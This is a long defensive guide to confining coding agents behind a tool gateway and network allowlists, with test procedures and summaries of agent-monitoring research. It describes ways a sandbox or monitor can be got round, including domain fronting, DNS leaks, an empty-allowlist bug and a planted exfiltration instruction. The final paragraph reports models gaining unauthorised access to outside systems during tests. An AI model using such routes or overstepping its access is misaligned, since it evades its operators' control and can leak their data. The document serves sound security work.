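An organisation can run the entire client inside the boundary, so that the client's file tools, hooks and local tool servers have the same network limits as its shell commands. Anthropic recommends a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime for this.

Docker Sandboxes works this way, running each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. According to Docker's *Local policy*, traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host, which checks every outbound request. Docker blocks UDP and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, and no policy rule can unblock them. A rule can permit other TCP traffic, such as SSH, to a particular address and port.

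Users choose among three starting policies. "Open" permits all traffic. "Balanced" permits a list of common development sites and blocks the rest. "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the model provider, until someone permits it. Without other controls, the developer can change the policy.

A company with Docker's governance plan can replace them with a central policy. According to Docker's *AI governance*, that policy also controls which host folders a sandbox can use and which MCP servers it can reach. An administrator could therefore set both the gateway rule and the network rule outside the client. The policy applies to licensed members' sandboxes on their own machines but doesn't restrict an agent that a developer starts outside Docker.

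Some organisations may prefer to build their own container. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex, with a firewall that permits only listed destinations. If the Codex sandbox is off inside the container, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including the developer's Codex credentials. OpenAI therefore advises using this arrangement only with trusted repositories.

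The container's allowlist also has to be longer than the list for shell commands, because it must include the gateway, the model provider and the sign-in service. Both lists apply if the client's sandbox stays on inside the container. Shell commands can then reach only the package registry and the code host, while the client can also reach the gateway. This doesn't always work, because containers often block system features that the inner sandbox needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case, but Anthropic advises using it only if the outer container provides the necessary isolation.

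The stronger boundary makes development less convenient. Someone has to maintain an image with the right compilers and tools, and decide which folders and credentials to make available inside it. Programs on the host machine, such as a test database or a browser used for signing in, may need special connections. Developers must ask the administrator to allow each new network host that a build requires. This setup is easiest to justify for unattended agents and for work on unfamiliar code, where nobody is watching each command.

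### What a hostname check can't establish

Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks connections based on the hostname alone. A program opening an HTTPS connection through a proxy gives it the hostname and then encrypts the rest, so the proxy can't read the full URL, the account the program is using or the data it sends.

Allowing a broad domain can give the agent access to accounts the company doesn't control. If the allowlist includes `github.com`, for example, the agent can reach other people's repositories as well as the company's. Both Anthropic and Docker warn that an agent could use such a domain to send data out. Docker's Balanced policy now permits `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which covers storage belonging to Microsoft's cloud customers in general. A rule for the model provider's domain has a similar limit, because the hostname doesn't identify the account that receives the data.

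The proxy also can't fully rely on the hostname, because the program supplies it. A large hosting provider may serve many unrelated sites from the same systems, so a program may name one site when it connects and request a different one inside the encrypted connection. This technique is called domain fronting. The proxy can't compare the two names without decrypting the request. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could reach hosts outside the allowlist this way.

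The address a domain name resolves to can also change, including between the proxy's check and the connection. OpenAI says Codex reduces this risk by checking what the name resolves to, but can't eliminate it. Where an attacker may control the DNS records that map names to addresses, OpenAI recommends further restrictions at a lower network layer.

TLS inspection helps only if the proxy applies rules to what it decrypts. Claude Code's `tlsTerminate` setting decrypts traffic to substitute credentials and adds no content filtering. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends replacing the built-in proxy with one that inspects requests. The replacement has to enforce the whole policy, because Claude Code's domain lists and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent through it. A company can instead keep Claude Code's domain list in force by having the built-in proxy forward permitted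 traffic to the company's central proxy.

Some programs accept only a particular certificate, so they refuse to connect through an inspecting proxy. Docker's *Network policies*, written for an earlier, experimental version of its sandboxes, describes a bypass for such programs. Bypassed traffic still has to match the hostname rules, but the proxy cannot detect domain fronting in it. An administrator should therefore keep the allowlist and any bypass list narrow. One way is to permit the company's own code host and package mirror instead of the public services, so that most of the content behind each permitted name is the company's own.

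### The empty allowlist that blocked nothing

A correct policy works only if the sandbox interprets it correctly. Claude Code builds its sandbox on Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. According to the official advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), versions of the runtime before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce network restrictions if the policy contained no allowed domains, so sandboxed code could make requests outside the sandbox.

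An empty list was documented to mean no network access. The security company Miggo traces the fault to a check that turned on network isolation only if the list had at least one entry. The corrected version isolates the command whenever a network configuration is present, even if its list is empty.

Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16, and the advisory appeared on 4 December 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives it a low severity score of 1.8 out of 10. The low score understates the consequence for an organisation that relied on an empty allowlist, because this was the strictest possible policy and it gave no network protection. An allowlist with one entry would have turned the restriction on. When the company retests its policy after an update, it should therefore include a request that the policy should block.

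### From remembered wrappers to kernel enforcement

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compares ways to ensure that an agent's actions pass through a gate. Khan tested six frameworks for building agents. Five could pause an action until a person approved it, but in all five a parallel action could go ahead during the pause. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before it happens. Like a tool gateway, it can stop only the actions that reach it, so Khan also examined how to make the gate hard to bypass.

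| Method | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Tools that a developer has wrapped | Any tool that the developer forgets |
| A static checker, which scans code without running it | Direct calls to known functions outside the wrapper | Calls that the program chooses while running, and the internals of other people's code |
| A network namespace where only the gate is reachable | All network traffic from the confined process | Files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
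| eBPF filters, small programs that run in the Linux kernel | IPv4 and IPv6 traffic to any address except the gate's | Files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
| A seccomp profile, which restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel | File writes, local sockets and shared memory in the tested profile | Any channel that the profile doesn't restrict |
| Landlock rules, which restrict access to files by path | Writes outside the permitted folder | Reading files, in the tested rules |

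The wrapper and the checker fail open. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool acts without the gate, possibly without anyone noticing. The kernel restrictions block the same tool the first time it tries to act and return an error, so someone has to fix the omission.

Khan ran all five Python frameworks in a network namespace where only the gate was reachable. SoundGate still worked with each of them, and the kernel refused an external connection from an unwrapped tool. In a separate test on Linux 6.8, the eBPF filters refused all four kinds of connection or message they were meant to block, while a connection to the gate succeeded.

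The seccomp test covered ways to act without the network. A stand-in for an unwrapped tool tried to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without confinement and failed under the profile, but the tool could still submit an action to the gate. Because the profile blocks every file write, Khan used Landlock to permit writes in one working folder. The kernel then blocked the tool's attempts to write elsewhere.

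These results show that the mechanisms can work, but they don't measure how often a real deployment would miss a channel. The framework tests used scripted plans and didn't contact a model, so the namespace could block access to everything except the gate. A working coding agent also needs to reach a model provider and usually a package registry, and each permitted destination is a route that the gate doesn't check.

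Khan states that the guarantee depends on the gate and the operating system being trustworthy, and that it doesn't cover a tool that gains higher privileges or exploits a kernel flaw. On any channel the organisation leaves unrestricted, protection still depends on developers remembering to use the gate. As with Chinaei's monitor, whoever deploys the gate is responsible for ensuring complete mediation.

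Khan prefers eBPF filters to a namespace where the kernel supports them, because the filters need no change to the network layout. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux already uses a namespace, but only for shell commands. An organisation could approximate Khan's arrangement for the whole client by running it in a container that can reach only the tool gateway, the model provider and the few hosts that builds need. Khan's mechanisms work only on Linux, so developers on other systems would need a Linux virtual machine or an equivalent.

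### Check what the agent does below the tool interface

A network restriction limits where a process can connect, but many harmful actions use permitted files and hosts. Two research systems also check individual actions at a level the agent's scripts can't bypass.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an unmodified agent in a microVM. Changes to the working directory and all network requests pass through a monitor on the host, whether they come from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted recipients. The monitor immediately releases actions that the policy supports and refuses those it forbids. It can hold an uncertain file change in a temporary copy while the agent continues, observe the consequences, and then ask a second language model to decide. For example, if the agent adds a script that later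 tries to send out a private key, the monitor can discard the script before it reaches the real project.

*AgentBouncer* works with the system calls described earlier. It blocks every direct outside connection, so network traffic has to pass through a proxy that decrypts web requests. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle almost every case. In an average task without an attack, a language model had to make only about 8 of 28,167 decisions. The model checks whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it.

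| | Kairos | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and planted instructions | 340 attacks during real software-repair tasks |
| Attacks that succeeded | 47.0% without it, 2.7% with it | 99.41% without it, 10.59% with it |
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 82.7% without it, 85.1% with it | 71.47% without it, 72.94% with it |
| Tasks completed if the system refused every uncertain action | 42.7% | 8.24% |
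| Added cost | About 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request; 17.7% more model tokens, or 33.6% under attack | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task, which is 79% more time and 38% more model cost |

The success rates come from different tests, so they don't show which system is safer. The Kairos figures also measure its decisions more than its isolation, because AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory. Hempel and colleagues therefore connected the monitor to those simulated calls and measured the microVM's delays separately. *AgentBouncer* intercepted real system calls in a development container, so its results are closer to a coding agent's ordinary work, but the test used only one agent.

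Both systems made the agent much less useful when they refused every action that fixed rules didn't permit. In AgentBouncer, this happened mainly because the rules blocked the agent from changing the repository it was supposed to repair. This is a reason to avoid a rigid policy for every file and process, but it doesn't show that a network allowlist would be as disruptive.

Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved steps that didn't look clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Kairos has a different weakness in open-ended work. On a second benchmark of such tasks, agents using Kairos completed 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent, because later steps sometimes depended on an action that the monitor was still holding.

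Kairos guarantees that no action leaves the microVM without passing the monitor, but only if the agent has no other channel to the outside and the host is trustworthy. It also treats the model provider as trusted, so it logs the agent's traffic to the provider and lets it through. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the monitor makes the right decision about each action.

Neither system removes the need for a tool gateway. Kairos observes a web request or a changed file, but not the tool's name or the meaning of its arguments. Hempel and colleagues therefore regard checks at the tool interface and at the boundary as complementary. A rule that lets an agent create support tickets but not delete them is easier to write at the gateway, where each action has a name. The boundary is better suited to stopping a script from bypassing the gateway to reach the ticket service.

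## Restrict traffic at the network edge and in cloud sessions

Programs outside the agent's sandbox, such as a second client or an approved local tool server, can still connect to external services. A company can catch those connections by restricting egress on its own network. The strictest form is default-deny egress, which blocks every outgoing connection except those on an allowlist.

### Laptops and agent servers need different rules

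For laptops, companies commonly use a forward proxy, a server that makes web requests on behalf of programs inside the network. The firewall blocks direct connections to the internet, so programs have to use the proxy. Anthropic documents how to give Claude Code the proxy's address, the company's certificate authority and a client certificate. A developer who removes the proxy address still can't connect directly, because the firewall blocks the connection.

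Default-deny egress is hard to apply to laptops because developers browse sites that nobody can list in advance, and the proxy can't reliably distinguish a browser's requests from an agent's. A more realistic rule for laptops allows general web traffic but blocks direct connections to tool servers. A short allowlist is practical for an agent that runs on its own server, where nobody browses the web.

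### A network policy for agents in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, an administrator can restrict an agent's connections with a network policy. This one permits the tool gateway, name resolution and a route to the model provider:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
    - to:
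        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tool-gateway}
      ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 8443}]
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
          podSelector:
            matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
      ports: [{protocol: UDP, port: 53}, {protocol: TCP, port: 53}]
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
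            matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: model-egress}
      ports: [{protocol: TCP, port: 3128}]
```

| Lines | Effect |
|---|---|
| `apiVersion`, `kind` and `name` | Define a standard Kubernetes network policy called `agent-egress` |
| `namespace: agents` | Places the policy in `agents`, a named section of the cluster |
| `podSelector: {}` | Applies the policy to every pod in that section; a pod is a group of containers that run together |
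| `policyTypes: ["Egress"]` | Blocks all outgoing connections from those pods, apart from the ones listed under `egress` |
| The `to` entry for `tool-gateway`, with port 8443 | Permits the tool gateway, on the port where its pods listen |
| The `to` entry for `kube-dns`, with port 53 | Permits the cluster's own name-resolution service |
| The `to` entry for `model-egress`, with port 3128 | Permits an egress gateway, here a proxy that forwards requests only to the model provider |

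The policy needs the egress gateway because standard Kubernetes policies identify destinations by label or IP address, not by hostname. The administrator puts `api.anthropic.com` on the proxy's allowlist and configures the agents to use the proxy for model requests.

Kubernetes relies on a separate network plugin to enforce these policies. If the plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts them, but nothing blocks the traffic. Policies are also cumulative, so anyone who can create another policy in `agents` can permit more destinations. Neither the agents nor the teams that run them should have that permission.

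A program can also leak data through DNS by encoding it in the names it looks up, because the cluster's resolver normally passes unfamiliar names to servers on the internet. In this design the proxy looks up the provider's address, so the administrator can configure the resolver to refuse the agents' lookups of outside names.

Cloud machines also have a metadata endpoint, a local address where software can get the machine's credentials. Anthropic warns that egress rules for a subnet don't intercept traffic to this address, and advises blocking it in the container.

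The tool servers need a matching rule that admits traffic only from the gateway. *MCP Gateway*, a guide from Tigera, which sells Kubernetes network security, recommends this restriction for approved tool servers in production.

### How security products recognise MCP

On a laptop with general web access, the proxy has to pick out MCP requests from other web traffic. For example, it has to recognize when a developer's client tries to connect directly to Sentry's tool server. In August, Cloudflare (2026) added automatic MCP detection to its secure web gateway, a forward proxy that applies a company's security rules to each request and is separate from the tool gateway.

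1. The client sends its request to `https://mcp.sentry.dev/mcp`, and software on the laptop routes the request through Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare decrypts the request. The client permits this because the company has installed a certificate on the laptop that makes it trust Cloudflare's proxy.
3. Cloudflare looks for signs of MCP. According to the news site Forkast, these are the headers `MCP-Protocol-Version`, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, and typical method names in the body.
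4. The administrator's rule blocks MCP requests to any host except the tool gateway, so the request never reaches Sentry.

The rule works for any client that sends its traffic this way, including one without its own allowlist. Cloudflare argues that a security team would otherwise have to reproduce its controls in every client employees use.

Cloudflare labels the MCP selector experimental, so an administrator should start by logging matches. Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* shows how to search existing logs for MCP patterns and create profiles that detect MCP method names. The results indicate which teams depend on direct connections and need a replacement behind the gateway.

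Cloudflare's portal lets a company route the tool gateway's own calls through the same secure web gateway, where the company can block sensitive data on its way to a tool server (Cloudflare, 2026). A rule that blocks MCP traffic to every host except the tool gateway could also block these calls. They may therefore need an exception, and the administrator should test the rule with the portal in use.

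### Traffic that the detection misses

The proxy can't observe messages between a client and a local tool server. Many local servers do call outside services, contrary to a report by PPC Land, a marketing news site, that they "never generate network traffic at all". Those calls look like ordinary web requests with no sign of MCP, as do a script's calls to a service's API. To block either kind, the administrator has to restrict access to the service's address or have the service refuse direct calls.

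Where the server or agent runs also determines which network carries its traffic. Runlayer, which sells a platform for agents and their tool connections, says that local MCP traffic comes from the device running the server, not from Runlayer's hosted service. Traffic from shell commands, web fetches and browsers in an agent's sandbox leaves through the agent's runtime. A company that allows or monitors only the platform's published addresses would therefore miss both.

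Without decryption, a proxy can't read MCP headers or bodies. It can still block a hostname used only for MCP, such as Sentry's, but if a service offers its website and tool server at one hostname, the company has to block both or neither. For applications that don't work with TLS inspection, Cloudflare gives a sample rule that exempts a whole category from inspection. The rule has no condition on the user or device, so it applies to everyone. An administrator should check which applications the category contains before using the rule.

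### Connectors that run on the provider's side

A company that uses Anthropic's models has to allow traffic to Anthropic's addresses, so the provider-run connectors described earlier remain reachable. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* says that all traffic to remote connectors starts in Anthropic's cloud, whether the person uses claude.ai, Claude Desktop, Cowork or the mobile app. A rule that blocks Slack's tool server on the company network therefore doesn't block a remote Slack connector.

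Administrators therefore have to control connectors through Anthropic's settings. Which settings work depends on how Anthropic delivers connectors to each kind of session:

| Where the user works | How connectors arrive | What can block them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal | Claude Code fetches them from the user's claude.ai account | `disableClaudeAiConnectors`, a denylist entry or `managed-mcp.json` |
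| A cloud session on Anthropic's machines | Anthropic delivers them to the session | An allowlist or denylist in server-managed settings |
| A cloud session on the company's machines | Anthropic delivers them through `api.anthropic.com` | The same lists, or `managed-mcp.json` on the machine |
| Local and SSH sessions in the desktop app | The app adds them inside its own process | Tool controls in claude.ai, or turning off Claude Code in the app |
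| Chat on claude.ai | Anthropic's servers call them | Tool controls in claude.ai |

For terminal sessions, an administrator can set `disableClaudeAiConnectors` to true in managed settings. A true value from any source takes precedence, so users can't reverse it. The setting doesn't affect connectors that the desktop app or a cloud host delivers.

A denylist can fail in cloud sessions because the session's proxy rewrites each connector's address, so an entry with its original URL doesn't match. A locked allowlist that contains only the tool gateway is safer because it blocks a connector regardless of how its address is rewritten.

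Of these settings, tool controls apply most widely. An organisation can mark a connector's tool as "blocked" in claude.ai, which removes it from chat, the desktop app and Claude Code. An administrator therefore can't block a tool in the desktop app's coding sessions but leave it available in chat. The milder "ask" setting makes Claude Code request approval for every call, but it doesn't apply in the desktop app's local and SSH sessions.

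The simplest measure is to avoid adding connectors for services behind the tool gateway. On Team and Enterprise plans, only administrators can add connectors, although Anthropic supplies a few itself. The company could instead add the tool gateway as a connector, so that people in chat and on phones use it too. The gateway would have to accept connections from Anthropic's cloud and require each person to sign in through OAuth, because Anthropic doesn't forward users' identities or IP addresses to tool servers.

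In an analysis of Claude Code's source code, Amplifying reports that hosted connectors use a separate hostname, `mcp-proxy.anthropic.com`. By blocking that host, a company could probably stop the connectors that Claude Code fetches for itself in a terminal while still permitting model requests. This wouldn't work for cloud sessions on the company's own machines, because their connectors use the same hostname as their other traffic to Anthropic. For those sessions, the company has to use `managed-mcp.json` or an allowlist. Anthropic notes that `managed-mcp.json` makes Claude Code skip every server that Anthropic delivers to the session.

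### Block other organisations' accounts at the same address

A developer could still sign in at the permitted address with a personal Claude account, which has its own connectors and none of the company's server-managed settings. Tenant restrictions prevent this on the company's network. They are available for Enterprise plans and for organisations in Anthropic's developer Console.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how they work. The company's proxy decrypts each request to Claude and adds a header that lists the permitted organisations:

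```
anthropic-allowed-org-ids: 550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000
```

Anthropic checks the account or API key against the list. If it belongs to an organisation that isn't on the list, Anthropic refuses the request with an error that mentions network policy. The check covers the website, the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens.

The proxy has to replace any copy of the header that arrives from the laptop, because otherwise a program could supply its own list of permitted organisations. For Claude's government service, Anthropic requires the proxy to remove the client's header before setting its own. The header can only narrow access, so adding an organisation to it doesn't give users an account there.

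ChatGPT Enterprise has an equivalent header, `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id`. OpenAI says it checks the user's workspace at sign-in, so an administrator should test separately whether it also blocks API keys from other organisations. For each other model provider, the company needs a separate restriction or has to block the provider's addresses.

Tenant restrictions work only where the company's proxy handles the traffic. A company can add the reverse control with Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, which describes an Enterprise feature that accepts the organisation's accounts only from approved addresses. With both controls on, the results are as follows:

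| Where the request comes from | Company account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| The company network | Works | Anthropic refuses it |
| A home network, without the company's proxy | Anthropic refuses it | Works |

A developer can therefore still use a personal account at home. The account can't use the company's tool gateway if sign-in requires an enrolled device, but the developer could give it company files already on the laptop.

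Neither control limits what someone can do within the permitted organisation. A company account with a Slack connector can still reach Slack from the company network, so administrators have to use tenant restrictions together with the connector settings.

### Sessions on the vendor's machines

GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI offer coding agents that run on the vendor's machines. The company's proxy doesn't handle connections from those machines, so the company depends on the vendor's firewall and settings.

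#### Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent has a firewall that is on by default. Its recommended allowlist permits common package registries, container registries and certificate authorities. However, GitHub documents several limits:

- The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts.
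- It works only in GitHub's Actions environment.
- Sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

The exclusion of MCP servers matters most for a tool gateway. Copilot's managed allowlist doesn't cover servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles. GitHub suggests using a firewall for those, but the agent's built-in firewall can't restrict them if it doesn't apply to MCP servers. An organisation therefore has to control who can change the agent profiles, or keep the cloud agent off in repositories where that risk is unacceptable.

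According to GitHub, Copilot cloud agent also can't connect to remote tool servers that use OAuth. A gateway that accepts only OAuth sign-in won't work with it, so the company would need to give the agent another credential, such as a service token with few permissions. For GitHub's built-in tool server, the agent's token can only read the current repository unless someone configures a broader one.

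GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisation owners can now set the firewall for all repositories. By default, each repository's own setting still determines whether it uses the firewall, and its administrators can add their own allowlist entries. An organisation that wants one rule for all repositories should set the firewall to "Enabled" and turn off custom repository rules. It can narrow its own allowlist entries by using full URLs, each of which permits only that path and the paths below it.

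#### Claude Code cloud sessions

Each Claude Code cloud session runs in an environment that has its own network setting. A new environment permits package registries and other common development hosts. Anthropic lists three kinds of traffic that don't go through this allowlist:

- Connector traffic travels through Anthropic's servers.
- GitHub traffic uses a separate proxy, which limits API requests to repositories attached to the session.
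- Requests to the hosts of a "network secret", a credential that Anthropic stores for the environment, usually succeed even if the allowlist omits those hosts.

Users can create their own environments, choose full network access and add network secrets. Anthropic does not offer an organisation-wide allowlist that administrators can apply to these environments. An Owner can create a shared environment with a standard allowlist and make it the default, but users can still select a different environment.

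The client rule therefore matters in cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that tool servers defined in a repository's `.mcp.json` file are available there, while servers a user added on a laptop are not. An administrator can use server-managed settings to deliver an allowlist that admits only the gateway. If a repository defines the gateway in `.mcp.json`, the environment's network list must also include the gateway's host.

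For firmer control, the company can run cloud sessions on its own machines, a feature in public beta. An Owner can then hide the Anthropic-hosted environments from everyone in the organisation. Anthropic tells operators to apply default-deny egress at their own network boundary because "the product can't verify or enforce this". Anthropic still receives prompts, responses and tool results, and stores the transcript.

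Sessions that a team starts from a Slack channel through Claude Tag can't download server-managed settings when they run on the company's machines. They need the gateway rule in the machine's own managed settings, as do sessions that use another model provider.

#### Codex cloud tasks

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex blocks internet access by default while the agent is working. Setup scripts run earlier with full internet access, so a malicious package could contact any host while the script installs it.

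Users can turn on network access for an environment and restrict it by domain and HTTP method. In OpenAI's example, a bug report contains a planted instruction to run a script that posts the latest commit to an attacker's server. A domain allowlist would block the server, and a rule that permits only `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS` would block the post. The method rule doesn't stop all leaks, because a `GET` request can carry data in its URL.

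| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code on Anthropic's machines | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default network access | Recommended allowlist | Package registries and other common hosts | None while the agent works |
| What the allowlist doesn't cover | MCP servers and setup steps | Connectors, GitHub traffic and most network-secret hosts | Setup scripts |
| Where the rule is set | Organisation or repository | Personal or shared environment | Environment |

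### The cost of maintaining an allowlist

Building software requires many outside hosts. According to Formal, a company that sells access-control software, those in Anthropic's example development container include the npm package registry, Anthropic's API, GitHub, an error-logging service, a feature-flag service and several hosts for Visual Studio Code. OpenAI's preset list of common dependencies for Codex has about 70 domains, including all of `google.com`, `azure.com` and `github.com`. These lists save administrators work, but such broad domains carry the risk described earlier. In Formal's example, an agent could send credentials out in an npm package or a GitHub gist (a small shareable file).

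The company's own package mirror and code host can replace some of these entries, but documentation is harder to mirror because developers need many different sites. Agents on servers could use a search or page-fetching tool behind the tool gateway, which logs each request. For laptops, the proxy could limit some documentation sites to HTTP methods that read data. The same restriction would break Git over HTTPS, which uses `POST` even to fetch code.

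New tools add exceptions to the network allowlist. For example, CodeRabbit, a code-review service, tells customers with restricted Claude Code cloud environments to allowlist its domains. Often nothing prompts administrators to remove these entries when a team stops using the tool. Entries can also become unnecessary when the client changes. Anthropic says its self-hosted runners don't need the Sentry and Statsig hosts that still appear in some older checklists.

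An administrator can keep exceptions from accumulating by recording who requested each one, limiting it to the workloads that need it and setting an expiry date. Logs help identify exceptions that nobody uses. Copilot cloud agent reports blocked requests in the pull request, with the address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer can decide whether the agent needed access.

Exemptions from TLS inspection need the same review. If an administrator exempts Claude's domains to fix a connection problem, the proxy can no longer add the tenant-restriction header, and personal accounts work again with no visible error. The company can detect this by regularly trying to sign in with an account from outside the organisation.

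Laptop traffic still needs to go through the proxy when the laptop leaves the office. The company can require an always-on VPN, or install software that sends traffic to a secure web gateway from any network. It can also apply the rule on the laptop itself. dope.security's *Blocking Personal Claude Accounts* describes a product that adds Anthropic's tenant-restriction header on the device, so the restriction also works at home or in an airport. A developer with administrator rights may be able to turn off any of this software.

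The company also has to decide what happens when the software can't reach the proxy. If it fails open, an outage gives the laptop a direct connection to every tool server. If it fails closed, a developer may be unable to work during the outage or sign in to a hotel's network. As a compromise, the company can let the laptop reach the open web but have the tool gateway and company services refuse its connections until the protected connection returns.

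## Test each route and work out what the layers guarantee together

Before it relies on the gateway, the organisation should test its controls on the devices and accounts its developers use. It should run the checks below in order and repeat them after every client update or policy change. Each test of a blocked request needs a similar request that should succeed, because a failure alone could come from a mistyped address or a service outage rather than a control.

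### Confirm which policy each device applies

The sample of devices should cover each operating system and delivery method. It should include a Windows machine with WSL, a device running the oldest client version the company permits, and a newly enrolled laptop with no saved policy. Cloud sessions and build machines need their own tests.

On each device, the tester runs `/status` in Claude Code and reads the "Setting sources" line. Anthropic documents the label that follows "Enterprise managed settings":

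| Label | Where the policy came from |
|---|---|
| `(remote)` | Anthropic's service or a Claude apps gateway |
| `(plist)` or `(HKLM)` | Device management or operating-system policy |
| `(file)` | A managed settings file on the device |
| A list ending in `merged` | Several sources that Claude Code combined |
| `(HKCU)` | The part of the Windows registry that the user can change |
| No managed entry | Claude Code found no managed source that sets a policy |

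A second line, "Skipped sources", lists any policy that reached the device but that Claude Code didn't select. This helps the tester tell a policy that never arrived from one that another source overrode.

The tester should run this check on the device, because the device management console may list the policy file as installed even when Claude Code can't read it and runs without it.

The check can also pass wrongly when the label is correct, because the label identifies the source but not the rules that Claude Code kept. Before version 2.1.283, a single invalid value could make Claude Code drop every sandbox setting except those for credentials. Newer versions treat most invalid on/off settings in the sandbox policy as if they were set to the strictest value. They still drop an invalid `failIfUnavailable`, so a machine that can't start the sandbox would run commands unsandboxed. The tester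 should therefore also run `claude doctor`, which lists each invalid entry with its source.

### Try to add a server that isn't on the list

One of two checks Anthropic describes for a company that uses `managed-mcp.json` is to run `claude mcp list`, which should show only the servers in the file and any the company supplies through `managedMcpServers`. If the user's own servers still appear, Claude Code isn't reading the file, and the administrator should check its path and the permissions on its parent folders. If the file's servers are missing, the diagnostics may show an error that prevented Claude Code from reading the file.

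The other check is to try adding a server:

```
claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp
```

Claude Code should refuse with an error stating that an enterprise configuration has exclusive control. The address doesn't have to belong to a real server, because Claude Code rejects the command before contacting anything. The test therefore covers only one way of adding a server to one client and doesn't test the network.

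When the policy is an allowlist, a clean test laptop can pass the first check even if the policy was never applied, because the gateway is the only server the tester has added. A better test is to add an unapproved server before the policy arrives, then confirm that it no longer loads afterward. The tester should repeat this with a server in a project's `.mcp.json` file and one in a plugin.

In other clients, an invented address may fail only because nothing answers there, so the company can instead run a harmless test server at an unapproved address. If the server's log contains a request from the client, the client contacted it despite the rule.

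Cloud sessions on the company's own machines need a different check because, if `managed-mcp.json` is present there, Claude Code leaves out other servers without telling the user. The machine logs a warning that names them, but only at the debug level, so the tester has to turn on debug logging.

### Request a blocked host from inside the sandbox

In the sandbox policy described earlier, shell commands can reach a package registry but not the error-reporting service. Four requests test this:

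| Request | Expected result | What another result means |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs `curl` against the package registry | Connects | The sandbox or the network may be blocking everything |
| The agent runs `curl` against the error-reporting service | Fails | The sandbox is off, or the service is on the list |
| The agent runs a program that ignores the proxy settings, against the registry | Fails | The command has a direct route to the network |
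| The tester runs `curl` against the error-reporting service in an ordinary terminal | Connects | The service is down or the network blocks it, so the agent's failed request doesn't test the sandbox |

The first request can reveal a false pass. If the policy's list of denied domains contains an invalid entry, Claude Code withholds the company's allowed domains until someone corrects the entry. The error-reporting service is then unreachable, as expected, but so is the registry.

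The tester should also confirm that the agent's command ran, because the model may decline to run it or a permission rule may stop it before the sandbox applies. Typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt isn't a substitute, because that usually bypasses the sandbox. Claude Code should exit at startup on a machine that lacks a package the sandbox needs.

To test the service's own check, the tester sends the service a direct API request with a credential that worked before the company restricted access. The service would refuse an expired or mistyped token anyway, so that refusal wouldn't show that it accepts requests only from the gateway.

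### Compare the service's log with the gateway's

These tests cover only the routes that the tester thought to try. The company may find others by comparing logs. The following invented figures cover one week of requests to the company's account at the error-reporting service. In this example, staff can still sign in to the service's website.

| Entries in the service's log | Requests |
|---|---|
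| All requests to the company's account | 10,000 |
| Requests that match a call in the gateway's log | 9,320 |
| A nightly build job with its own approved credential | 510 |
| People using the service's website | 110 |
| Unexplained remainder | 60 |

The gateway recorded 8,150 calls that week. Subtracting this from 10,000 gives 1,850, which greatly overstates the number of bypasses. One tool call can produce several requests, such as when it fetches several pages of results, and some direct requests have an approved purpose. The company should match individual entries by a shared request number if both logs have one, and otherwise by time, credential and type of request. Matching by credential alone would hide requests from someone who had copied the gateway's credential.

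Suppose 40 of the gateway's 8,150 calls have no matching request in the service's log. Some may have timed out before they reached the service. A much larger number would suggest that the service's log is incomplete, and the true remainder could then be higher than 60.

The remaining 60 requests are 0.6% of the total. Suppose 52 of them used one developer's personal token and came from the company network. The administrator can revoke the token and ask what the developer needed it for. The log can't show whether the developer or an agent chose to send the requests, because both would use the same token.

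Some calls may have bypassed the gateway even if the remainder is zero. The comparison covers only one company account at one service, so it omits requests to public services and personal accounts. Some services may also log changes but not reads. To measure how much the comparison misses, the tester can send 20 direct requests at known times. If only 15 appear in the remainder, the comparison missed a quarter of them.

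A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The search left out transcripts from a group of tests that also had access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. A company that compares logs only for the services behind its gateway could make a similar mistake, so it should also check its network and sign-in records for other services.

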